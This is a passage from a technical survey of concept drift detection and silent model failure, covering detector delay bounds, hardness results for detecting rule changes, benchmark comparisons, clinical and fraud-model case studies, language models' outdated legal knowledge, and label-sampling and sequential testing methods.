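KSWIN compares a recent window with an older one of the same size n. It measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which for a record of right and wrong predictions is simply the difference in error rates. It signals drift when the gap exceeds √(−ln α / n), where α is a chosen significance level. With α = 0.001, windows of 44 examples are enough for a difference of 40 percentage points, but a difference of 2 points needs windows of about 17,300. (ADWIN, described earlier, also compares old and new data but chooses the split itself.)

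Some detectors need no labels. D3, for example, trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones and signals drift if the classifier does well.

### The cost in delay

A detector that reacts faster also raises more false alarms. Let γ be the average number of examples between false alarms when nothing has changed. For large γ, the shortest possible average delay in the worst case is about

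ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. For an error rate that changes from p to q,

D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each example after the change adds D units on average, and the detector needs ln γ units to raise an alarm. The table applies the formula with one false alarm per million examples. The last column counts the extra mistakes made during the delay, compared with the number expected at the old error rate.

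| Error before | Error after | Delay in labelled examples | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 27 | 11 |
| 10% | 20% | 311 | 31 |
| 10% | 12% | 6,600 | 130 |
| 10% | 11% | 25,600 | 256 |

Halving a small rise in the error rate roughly quadruples the delay in detecting it, so smaller rises cause more extra mistakes in total before they are detected. By comparison, cutting false alarms from one per thousand examples to one per million only doubles the delay.

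CUSUM, a method E. S. Page published in 1954, achieves this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with the first proof, in 1971, that no method can do much better when γ is large. To detect a jump in the error rate from 10 to 50 per cent, CUSUM keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it. Each mistake adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and each correct prediction subtracts ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. CUSUM signals drift when the total reaches ln γ, which is 13.8 here. Before the jump, these steps average −0.37 per message, so the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards they average +0.51.

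CUSUM requires the error rates before and after the change to be specified in advance. If a detector is built for a jump to 50 per cent but the error rate rises only to 12 per cent, its running total still falls by an average of 0.32 per example, so it will rarely detect the change. The total tends to rise only if the new error rate exceeds about 27 per cent. The delay formula also assumes that examples are independent, so detection can be harder in real streams, where they may not be.

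### Any change in the joint distribution is detectable

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish detecting any change in the joint distribution from detecting a change in the rule. For the first task, they restate their earlier result that there is a universal detector, meaning one that works for every possible kind of drift given enough data.

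The result follows from defining drift as statistical dependence between the data and the time stamp. Detecting drift then means testing for independence, which statisticians know how to do. One way is to measure how strongly the messages and labels in a mailbox are related to their dates, then shuffle the dates 999 times and measure again after each shuffle. If nothing has drifted and the messages are independent, every order is equally likely, so the real order has only a 1 per cent chance of ranking among the ten strongest of the 1,000 orders measured. Signalling drift only when it does keeps the false-alarm probability at 1 per cent, whatever the distribution.

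No fixed number of examples is enough to detect every change in a distribution, because a change can be arbitrarily small.

### A change in the rule alone is not

A universal detector for the joint distribution also reacts to virtual drift. To detect only real drift, it would have to ignore every change in the inputs that leaves the rule unchanged. Hinder and colleagues proved that the rule is fixed exactly when the label and the time are independent *given the input*. If the rule for spam is fixed, then once we know what a message looks like, its date gives no further information about whether it is spam.

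Conditional independence is much harder to test. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if the inputs are continuous and a test's false-alarm probability is at most α whenever conditional independence holds, its probability of detecting any given violation is also at most α. However large the sample, a test that limits false alarms to 1 per cent is therefore no better than one that ignores the data and signals drift at random 1 per cent of the time.

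Drift is hard to detect from data because a fixed but complicated rule can produce the same labels as a changing one. Suppose messages with a spam score above 0.5 are spam in January and legitimate in February. A fixed rule could produce the same labels if it treated scores ending in an odd digit one way and scores ending in an even digit the other way, and if January's scores all ended in odd digits and February's in even ones. A detector could check for this pattern, but there are endless other ways to divide the scores into two finely interleaved sets, and no finite sample can rule them all out. A detector that avoids false alarms in all these cases must also miss real changes in the rule.

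Shah and Peters point out that the theorem needs continuous inputs. If a filter sees only whether a message contains a link, we can run two ordinary tests that compare labels before and after a date, one for messages with links and one for messages without. A score with billions of possible values almost never repeats, so in practice testing is nearly as difficult as with a continuous input.

Other assumptions can make real drift detectable. If the input distribution is known to be fixed, any change in the joint distribution must come from a change in the rule. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a shape for one of the conditional distributions. For a spam filter, one could assume that messages with higher scores are always at least as likely to be spam, which rules out the trick with odd and even digits. Oda tested a monitor that tracks real and virtual drift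 separately, and it raised no false alarms, missed no drift and always identified the type. This result is consistent with the theorem because the test used a few artificial streams with simple rules.

Hinder and colleagues suggest using a detector for the joint distribution to find possible change points, then applying a test for real drift that suits the data.

### When the error rate gives the wrong answer

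Many detectors treat a change in a model's error rate as a sign of real drift. Hinder and colleagues proved that for any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, even without label noise, the error rate can change when there is no real drift and stay the same when there is.

In one direction, the rule changes but the best classifier and its error rate stay the same. The proof counts the possibilities on m equally common inputs. There are 2^m ways to label them. The class can classify them in at most (em/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718, and a classifier can make anywhere from 0 to m mistakes. If

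2^m > (em/d)^d · (m + 1),

there are more labellings than combinations of a best classifier and a number of mistakes, so two different labellings must share both. About 4(d + 1) inputs are enough. For thresholds, with d = 1 and m = 8, the left side is 256 and the right side about 196.

Drift can change the labels without changing which threshold filter is best or how often it errs. Suppose spam scores are whole numbers from 1 to 6, all equally common. At first, messages that score 1, 4, 5 or 6 are spam. Later, only those that score 4 or 5 are. The labels have changed for a third of all messages, but in both periods the best threshold filter flags scores of 4 and above and errs on one message in six.

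Missing this change does no harm to someone who will only use a threshold filter. But a filter that flags scores between two cut-offs could now be right every time, which was impossible before. The change also matters to anyone monitoring the process itself, such as an engineer looking for leaks in a water network.

The error rate can also change when the rule does not. Suppose low-scoring messages are always spam and high-scoring ones are always legitimate. If all messages have low scores at first, a threshold filter that flags everything makes no mistakes. If all messages later have high scores, the same filter is always wrong. It needs replacing, even though the rule relating scores to labels has not changed.

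A more flexible class avoids this problem in theory. If the class can approximate every continuous function and the learner minimises squared error, the best time-dependent model beats the best fixed one exactly when the rule changes. But such a class has infinite VC dimension, and finding its best model can take a lot of data. Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend a class rich enough for the expected distributions but small enough to learn quickly.

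If the goal is only to know when to retrain, the error rate can be reliable under a weaker condition: the lowest achievable error must stay constant. In their earlier paper on decision boundaries, Hinder and colleagues proved that the error then rises exactly when retraining would help, for a learner that finds the best model given enough data. The first section's example of virtual drift violates this condition because even the best filter's error rose.

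### How detectors perform when the drift is known

Hinder and colleagues tested detectors on streams of six blocks with 250 examples each. The inputs changed at most of the boundaries between blocks, but the rule changed only at the start of the fourth. Only an alarm in the first half of that block counted as correct. The table gives average F1 scores over 200 runs, where 1 means a detector found every change in the rule and raised no false alarms.

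| Detector and model | Electricity | Forest Covertype | Random RBF | SEA | STAGGER | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN, decision rules | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| HDDM, bagged trees | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| DDM, nearest neighbours | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| ADWIN, boosted trees | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ShapeDD (ignores the error rate) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

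With the same model, KSWIN was almost perfect on STAGGER's simple concepts but useless on SEA, where the rule is a numerical threshold, because it failed to signal drift. DDM had the opposite problem on the electricity data, raising false alarms in 5.4 of the 7 half-blocks where nothing had changed. ShapeDD looks for any change in the distribution, so even a perfect version would score only 0.33, according to the paper's calculation. It rarely signalled drift when nothing had changed.

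Short blocks explain part of these failures, because an alarm counted as correct only if it came within 125 examples. If we accept one false alarm per stream of 1,500 examples, the delay formula implies that an error rate of 10 per cent would have to rise to about 22 per cent before even the best detector would, on average, react in time.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point. Before testing a detector on one dataset, they tuned it on the others. The table gives average F1 scores for four of the detectors under sudden drift.

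| Detector | Drop high values of a feature | Reorder the features | Make one class rarer | Relabel one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED, which monitors errors, scored highest of the 14 detectors on relabelling, but its score was only 0.37. ABCD(X) detected reordered features almost perfectly, but it cannot detect relabelling because the inputs stay the same. GMA found nearly every drift, but at least nine in ten of its alarms were false.

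The model whose errors a detector monitors can matter as much as the detector. In Cerqueira and colleagues' comparison of models on the electricity data, Page-Hinkley's F1 score for relabelling was 0.02 with a single decision tree and 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, although they conclude that the detector is ineffective regardless of tuning.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) found similar differences on an artificial stream with gradual drift. DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier, but only 1,408 with a decision tree. On a score combining false alarms, delay and missed drifts, it was the best of three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the decision tree. The researchers then compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, using one simple type of model to make the comparison fairer. No detector was best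 on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but reacted slowly.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* evaluated 15 methods by how well the model predicted after adapting, rather than by whether the alarms were correct. It measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On artificial streams with sudden drift, six window-based detectors all averaged 0.55 with naive Bayes and 0.60 or 0.61 with decision trees, while Adaptive Random Forest reached 0.94 with decision trees. The choice of learner therefore mattered far more than the choice of detector. The results on the two real streams are less trustworthy because KSWIN's four scores are identical to those of FTDD, a different kind of detector, and the other detectors' scores also match almost completely. This may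 be a copying error.

### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Researchers could score these alarms because they had introduced the drift themselves. In an ordinary data stream, nobody knows when the distribution changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this makes drift detection ill-posed, and that the drift a detector finds depends on how it divides the data.

In their example, the mean of a normal distribution rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, with a standard deviation of 1. A detector has to split the data somewhere to compare the start with the end. A split in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5. A split at step 90 gives about 4.5 and 9.5, so the second average is close to the final mean but the first is far from the starting mean. Both splits show a difference of about 5, half the actual shift.

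This is a good reason to distrust a detector's estimate of how much has changed, but the drift is still detectable, because either split shows a gap of five standard deviations. Hinder and colleagues note that for every kind of drift, there is some point in time at which the distributions before and after differ. A split in the wrong place can still hide drift. For example, if a spam campaign runs through the middle half of a year, the two halves of the year look the same, but the first quarter differs from the rest.

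A stronger objection is that nobody can check the alarms. Better accuracy after an alarm does not prove that the alarm was right. Gower-Winter and colleagues cite evidence that detectors that signal drift more often tend to improve accuracy, up to a point. The reason may be autocorrelation rather than drift, as on Forest Covertype. But Hinder and colleagues found that more frequent resets lowered a model's accuracy on shuffled streams without drift.

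The positive theorem does not settle the dispute, because it relies on two assumptions that real streams often violate. The first is that the number of examples can grow without limit *within a fixed period*, as if a mailbox could receive more and more messages from the same year. In practice, a longer record covers more time, and each moment may supply only one example. The theorem is still a useful guide if a concept lasts for 100,000 messages, but if the concept lasts for only 20, there may never be enough data to detect it.

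The second assumption is that the examples are independent. Suppose labels come in runs of 12, with the label of each run drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The difference in the share of spam between the two halves of a long stream then typically varies about 3.5 (√12) times as much as it would if the labels were independent. Shuffling the dates breaks up the runs and removes this extra variation, so a test that should give false alarms 1 per cent of the time would give them about 46 per cent of the time.

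Whether those alarms are false depends on whether we count each run as a short-lived concept. We often can't determine this from a single recorded sequence, as with the runs of labels on Forest Covertype. Whether such a sequence drifted then has no answer unless we assume something about how quickly dependence fades. Gower-Winter and colleagues are right that detection is ill-posed in that situation, but it is well-posed when each concept supplies many independent examples, and they say they do not dispute the theory.

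## When does a model fail silently?

A model fails silently when its true error rises and its operator's monitoring doesn't reveal the rise in time. The operator may be watching the wrong quantity, comparing it with the wrong reference or waiting for labels that come too late. Silent failure can happen in at least six ways, and researchers have documented several of them in real data.

### A changed rule and late labels

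Suppose a bank's fraud alarm checks 1,000 payments a day and misclassifies 2 per cent of them. Fraud then moves from one kind of purchase to another while the mix of payments stays the same, and the error rate rises to 7 per cent. If the bank learns whether each payment was fraudulent 90 days after it is made, the alarm makes 4,500 extra mistakes before the bank receives its first label from after the change. Monitoring the inputs or the share of flagged payments would not reveal the change, because both stay the same.

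The network-connection data mentioned earlier contain a change like this. Most of the connections that were once harmless became intrusions. A detector that had learned to pass them would have kept doing so.

Comparing several models may not reveal a silent failure either. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five classifiers on each of three benchmark datasets, one of credit-card fraud and two of network intrusions. Each classifier received a different 60 per cent of the features, yet their scores had an average correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. Models this similar will rarely disagree enough to signal a problem. Wang also reweighted the classifiers by their recent performance, which cut missed positives by 20 to 22 per cent when the data shifted, but measuring that performance requires the labels that arrive late.

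Neither example comes from a deployed system. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because a firm that published how its alarm failed would also be giving that information to fraudsters.

### Slow change and a moving reference

Suppose an operator compares each month's error with the previous month's and investigates any rise of more than 2 percentage points. If the error grows by half a point a month, no month triggers an investigation, and after two years the error has risen from 5 to 17 per cent. Comparing each month with the first would have triggered one after five months.

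EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, gradually came to overestimate that risk more and more over a decade. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, so predicted deaths went from 1.4 times to 2.7 times the actual number. By the end, a hospital with average results would have appeared to prevent almost two thirds of its expected deaths.

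The assumption that failed was that patients with the same risk factors would remain equally likely to die over time. The c-statistic, a common measure of such models, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 and did not reveal the failure. It is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Researchers found the problem by comparing predicted with actual deaths. EuroSCORE already predicted too many deaths in 2001, so only the growth of that excess afterwards is evidence of drift during the decade.

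Models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals were trained on admissions from 2003. Up to 2012, they increasingly overestimated the risk while their c-statistic stayed near 0.75, whichever algorithm the researchers used.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied whether models get worse with age even when the data don't change abruptly. They tested four kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. All the models fitted well at first, but 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse with age. On one dataset, a neural network deteriorated after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases,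 the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad results widened, which would not show up if only the median error were monitored.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. However, a frozen model's expected error cannot change if every example is an independent draw from one distribution, so either the distributions changed or the examples depended on one another. The study excluded datasets with abrupt jumps, but the rule could still have changed gradually. The study is therefore stronger evidence that harmful drift can be hard to see in the data than that models age without drift.

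### An average that hides a failing group

Suppose 5 per cent of a mailbox's messages are in Portuguese, and the filter's error on them rises from 4 to 44 per cent while its error on the rest falls from 4 to 2 per cent. The overall error rises only from 4 to 4.1 per cent.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, searched for such cases among 242 medical outcomes, including diagnoses, abnormal test results and procedures. For each year from 2015 to 2020 with suitable data, they tested whether a model trained on the previous year's data predicted the current year worse than one trained on the current year's data. They found a shift in the whole population in 9.7 per cent of 1,010 such comparisons, but a shift in some group of patients in 93.0 per cent.

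One cause was that Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations. The share of all patients who had one fell from 0.52 to 0.35 per cent, and among patients with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent. A model that had learned to associate heart failure with consultations was suddenly wrong about those patients in particular.

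The figure of 93 per cent comes from an algorithm that searched for patients on whom the old model did worse than the new one, and that could use the outcome itself to define the group. An operator could not necessarily have named that group beforehand. However, Ji and colleagues tested each group on separate data, which guards against chance patterns.

Updating a model can restore its average performance while it still performs worse for one group. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models of surgical complications on US veterans' data from 2013 and followed them until 2023, using 1.74 million operations in all. They monitored overall calibration with ADWIN and updated a model whenever its calibration worsened. Four updates kept the pneumonia model's calibration stable. But its accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for white patients, and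 the updates improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap.

The calibration gap between these two groups was mostly stable, so even checking calibration by group would have given little warning. Davis and colleagues found a gap in accuracy only when they measured accuracy by group. Their experiments were retrospective and modelled on a widely used surgical calculator, but did not test the calculator itself.

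### A regime that drops out of the window

Suppose a spam filter trains on the last 90 days of mail. From April, its window contains none of the parcel scams from the previous December. Its prequential error stays low all summer because there are no parcel scams to misclassify. If 100 parcel scams arrive every day in December, and the filter catches 40 per cent of them instead of 95, it misses 60 a day instead of 5 until it relearns them.

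Old law poses a similar problem for language models, because courts often have to apply the version in force when the events took place. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested three models on 113 questions about German law that required an older version of a provision. The models reached the right outcome on 35 to 50 per cent of the questions without access to the statutes, and on 44 to 81 per cent when given the correct version.

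The models may never have learned the older law well, so this does not prove that they had forgotten it. Web search was also an unreliable remedy. The models that used it did markedly better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return current versions of a statute.

### Labels that depend on the model's decisions

Suppose a filter deletes every message it flags, and the mailbox owner reports only the spam that gets through. Out of 100 spam and 900 legitimate messages, the filter deletes 90 spam and 9 legitimate ones, so its error is 1.9 per cent. Later it still deletes 90 spam but 180 legitimate ones, and its error rises to 19 per cent. The share of spam in the inbox, which is all the owner can measure, rises only from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent. The number of deletions also rises, but a wave of spam would raise it too.

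A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a model correctly gives patients a 20 per cent risk and treatment halves it, the model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. A new model trained on these outcomes would learn that such patients are fairly safe, and if doctors then withheld treatment, the risk would return to 20 per cent. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. The effect of treatment guided by a risk score can therefore look like drift.

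### Confidence fitted to the old rule

A spam filter calculates its confidence from the message alone. Suppose it classifies messages with a certain phrase as legitimate with 95 per cent confidence, and it is right about 95 per cent of them. If spammers adopt the phrase and now send 95 per cent of the messages that contain it, the filter's confidence for those messages stays at 95 per cent, but its accuracy falls to 5 per cent. Its average confidence across all messages changes only if the mix of messages does.

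Language models face this problem when people use them after their training data end. Prior and colleagues also prepared 115 questions about German provisions that changed after 1 November 2024, when the training data of the two models they tested had already ended. For example, a tenant who objects to an eviction notice used to need a signed letter, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

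Prior and colleagues told both models to decline if they lacked the necessary information. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined and reached the right outcome on 40 per cent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and was right on 24 per cent. Refusals were therefore a poor warning that the law had changed. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any answer. When given the version of the statute in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome on 83 to 87 per cent of the questions.

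The test revealed the failure because it used dated versions of each provision. Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and a model that applies the old law would be expected to score lower. But outdated knowledge probably does not fully explain the failure, because the newer models did little better on the questions about older law, which did not depend on anything that happened after their training.

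In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly in six smaller models. They asked the models who held posts such as head of government or team coach, and looked for outdated answers, which had been true during training but no longer were. A check that rejected answers with high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, let 55 per cent of the outdated answers through. The models were more confident in 31 per cent of the outdated answers than in the median correct answer.

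Outdated answers had higher entropy than correct ones on average, so confidence was somewhat useful for detecting them. Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.95, but its training required examples of facts already known to have changed.

A model's description of its own knowledge can also be out of date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for periods after the second quarter of 2021, but its self-reported knowledge extended to early 2023. The model's developer states a cutoff of December 2023, ten quarters after the measured one.

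### Poor performance without silent drift

Some models are weak from the start. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which a hospital warning system for sepsis detected 33 per cent of cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. These figures are not evidence of drift without earlier results showing that the system once did better.

The choice of measure can also hide an existing weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the system's second version. Its AUC was 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction counted, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that performance also varied across four US health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to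 0.92.

Other drift is easy to notice. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sepsis model produced 43 per cent more alerts as the mix of patients changed, and its hospital temporarily switched it off.

A decline in a language model's accuracy on recent facts can have several causes. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that accuracy on questions about daily news fell slowly before the end of training and faster afterwards. But *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with the year of a medical guideline, without a sharp drop at the cutoff, possibly because newer guidelines appear less often in the training data. Wording also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) found that the decline after the cutoff disappeared when a language model rephrased the questions, so steady scores do not prove that a model is up to date.

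### Assumptions and symptoms

| Assumption | What violates it | What the operator sees | True error | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels arrive before the rule changes much | Fraud moves to another kind of purchase | Same inputs and same share of flags | Rises at once | Prompt labels for a random sample |
| Last month is a good reference | A small change every month | Every comparison passes | Rises steadily | Comparison with a fixed early baseline |
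| A good ranking means accurate risks | Everyone's risk falls | A steady c-statistic | Predicted risks become too high | Predicted against actual outcomes |
| The average represents every group | A change that affects one group | Steady overall error | Rises sharply in that group | Error by group |
| Old regimes will not return | Seasonal scams, cases under older law | Low error on current data | Rises when the regime returns | A stored test set from the old regime |
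| Labelled cases represent all cases | Deleted mail, refused loans | Low error among labelled cases | Rises among the rest | Random exceptions to the model's decisions |
| Confidence still matches accuracy | A new rule for familiar inputs | High confidence, few refusals | Rises on those inputs | Confidence against recent labels |

### Labelling a random sample

Suppose a model's error is known to be 10 per cent, and its operator wants to notice a rise to 15 per cent. In a random sample of n labelled cases, the observed error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error. Setting the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above 10 per cent limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5 per cent. To catch a real rise 90 per cent of the time, the alarm must also lie 1.282 standard deviations below 15 per cent. Both conditions hold when

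n = ((1.645 · √(0.10 · 0.90) + 1.282 · √(0.15 · 0.85)) / 0.05)² ≈ 362.

The operator therefore needs about 360 labels and should investigate if more than 12.6 per cent of the predictions are wrong. If the old error rate is also estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 750 labels.

This check works without any assumption about the inputs or the rule, but the sample has to be random and its labels correct. The sample must include cases the model would normally block, so a spam filter has to save some deleted messages for review, and a lender has to grant some loans it would otherwise refuse. The labels must also arrive promptly, which is possible for spam but not for loan defaults.

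Detecting a rise in error within a small group takes many more labels. If the group makes up 5 per cent of cases, about 7,200 randomly chosen cases must be labelled to include 362 from the group. If the groups are not separated, the same 5-point rise in this group's error raises the overall error by only 0.25 points, which would take about 125,000 labels to detect.

Checking error by group requires the operator to know which groups to examine. Testing 100 groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, produces about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. Monitoring clusters of similar inputs, as Cabrera Martin and colleagues do, avoids choosing groups by hand but helps only if the clusters roughly match the groups affected by drift.

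### Old test sets and newly trained models

A frozen model always gives the same answers on a stored test set, so its score there cannot reveal drift. For a model that is retrained, the test set shows what each new version has forgotten. For example, the filter with the 90-day window would already do badly on last December's scams in April, leaving months to correct it. This check assumes that the old labels still apply to such cases and that someone has stored examples of the regime that will return.

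Training a new model only on recent data and comparing it with the old one shows whether the old model is out of date. In Ji and colleagues' data, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy fell from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent in 2020. The model trained on 2019 data had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, so comparing it only with its own past performance would not have revealed a problem. But a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

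Across all 1,010 comparisons, comparing the old model's error with its own past error flagged 72 cases. In 35 of these, a new model was not significantly better. The check also missed 61 of the 98 cases in which a new model was significantly better. Vela and colleagues also measured ageing against a model's own past error, so some of the 91 per cent they reported may reflect data that became harder to predict. Their random starting dates remove only part of this effect.

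The comparison works only if there are enough recent labels to train a good new model. With too few, the old model can score better even if it is out of date. The comparison also shows only whether retraining would help. If messages become harder for every model to classify, the old and new models do equally badly, and the operator needs a random sample to learn that the error has risen.

### Tests that are valid at any time

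An operator who repeats a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests that are valid at any time avoid this problem. One way to build such a test is to bet imaginary money against the claim that the error rate is at most 10 per cent. The stake starts at 1. Each mistake multiplies it by 1.5, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.944. If the error rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 1. An operator who raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

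If the error is 15 per cent from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 250 labels on average. But a long period without drift slows the test. After 1,000 labels at an error of 10 per cent, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.00002, and a rise to 15 per cent then takes more than 1,100 further labels to detect. CUSUM, whose total never falls below zero, avoids this delay but will eventually raise a false alarm. Both methods assume that past examples do not make the next mistake more likely.

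*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses a sequential test to decide whether an updated model is worse than the current one. When two classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference between their error rates. If they disagree on 2 per cent of cases, their error rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points, which can be established without labels. When this limit is not enough to decide, the method labels a sample of the disagreements. In tests on replayed data, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary random labelling. Of the harmless updates, 56 per cent passed without any labels.

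The main guarantee assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and it covers only the difference between the models. If the rule changes so that both models are wrong about the same cases, they still agree, and the update can pass without any labels even though the true error is high.

Small losses can also add up over a series of updates, a problem known as bio-creep. If each update is allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the model it replaces, ten updates can raise the error by almost 10 points even though each one passed a valid test. Testing each update against the original model as well as the latest one would limit the total increase.
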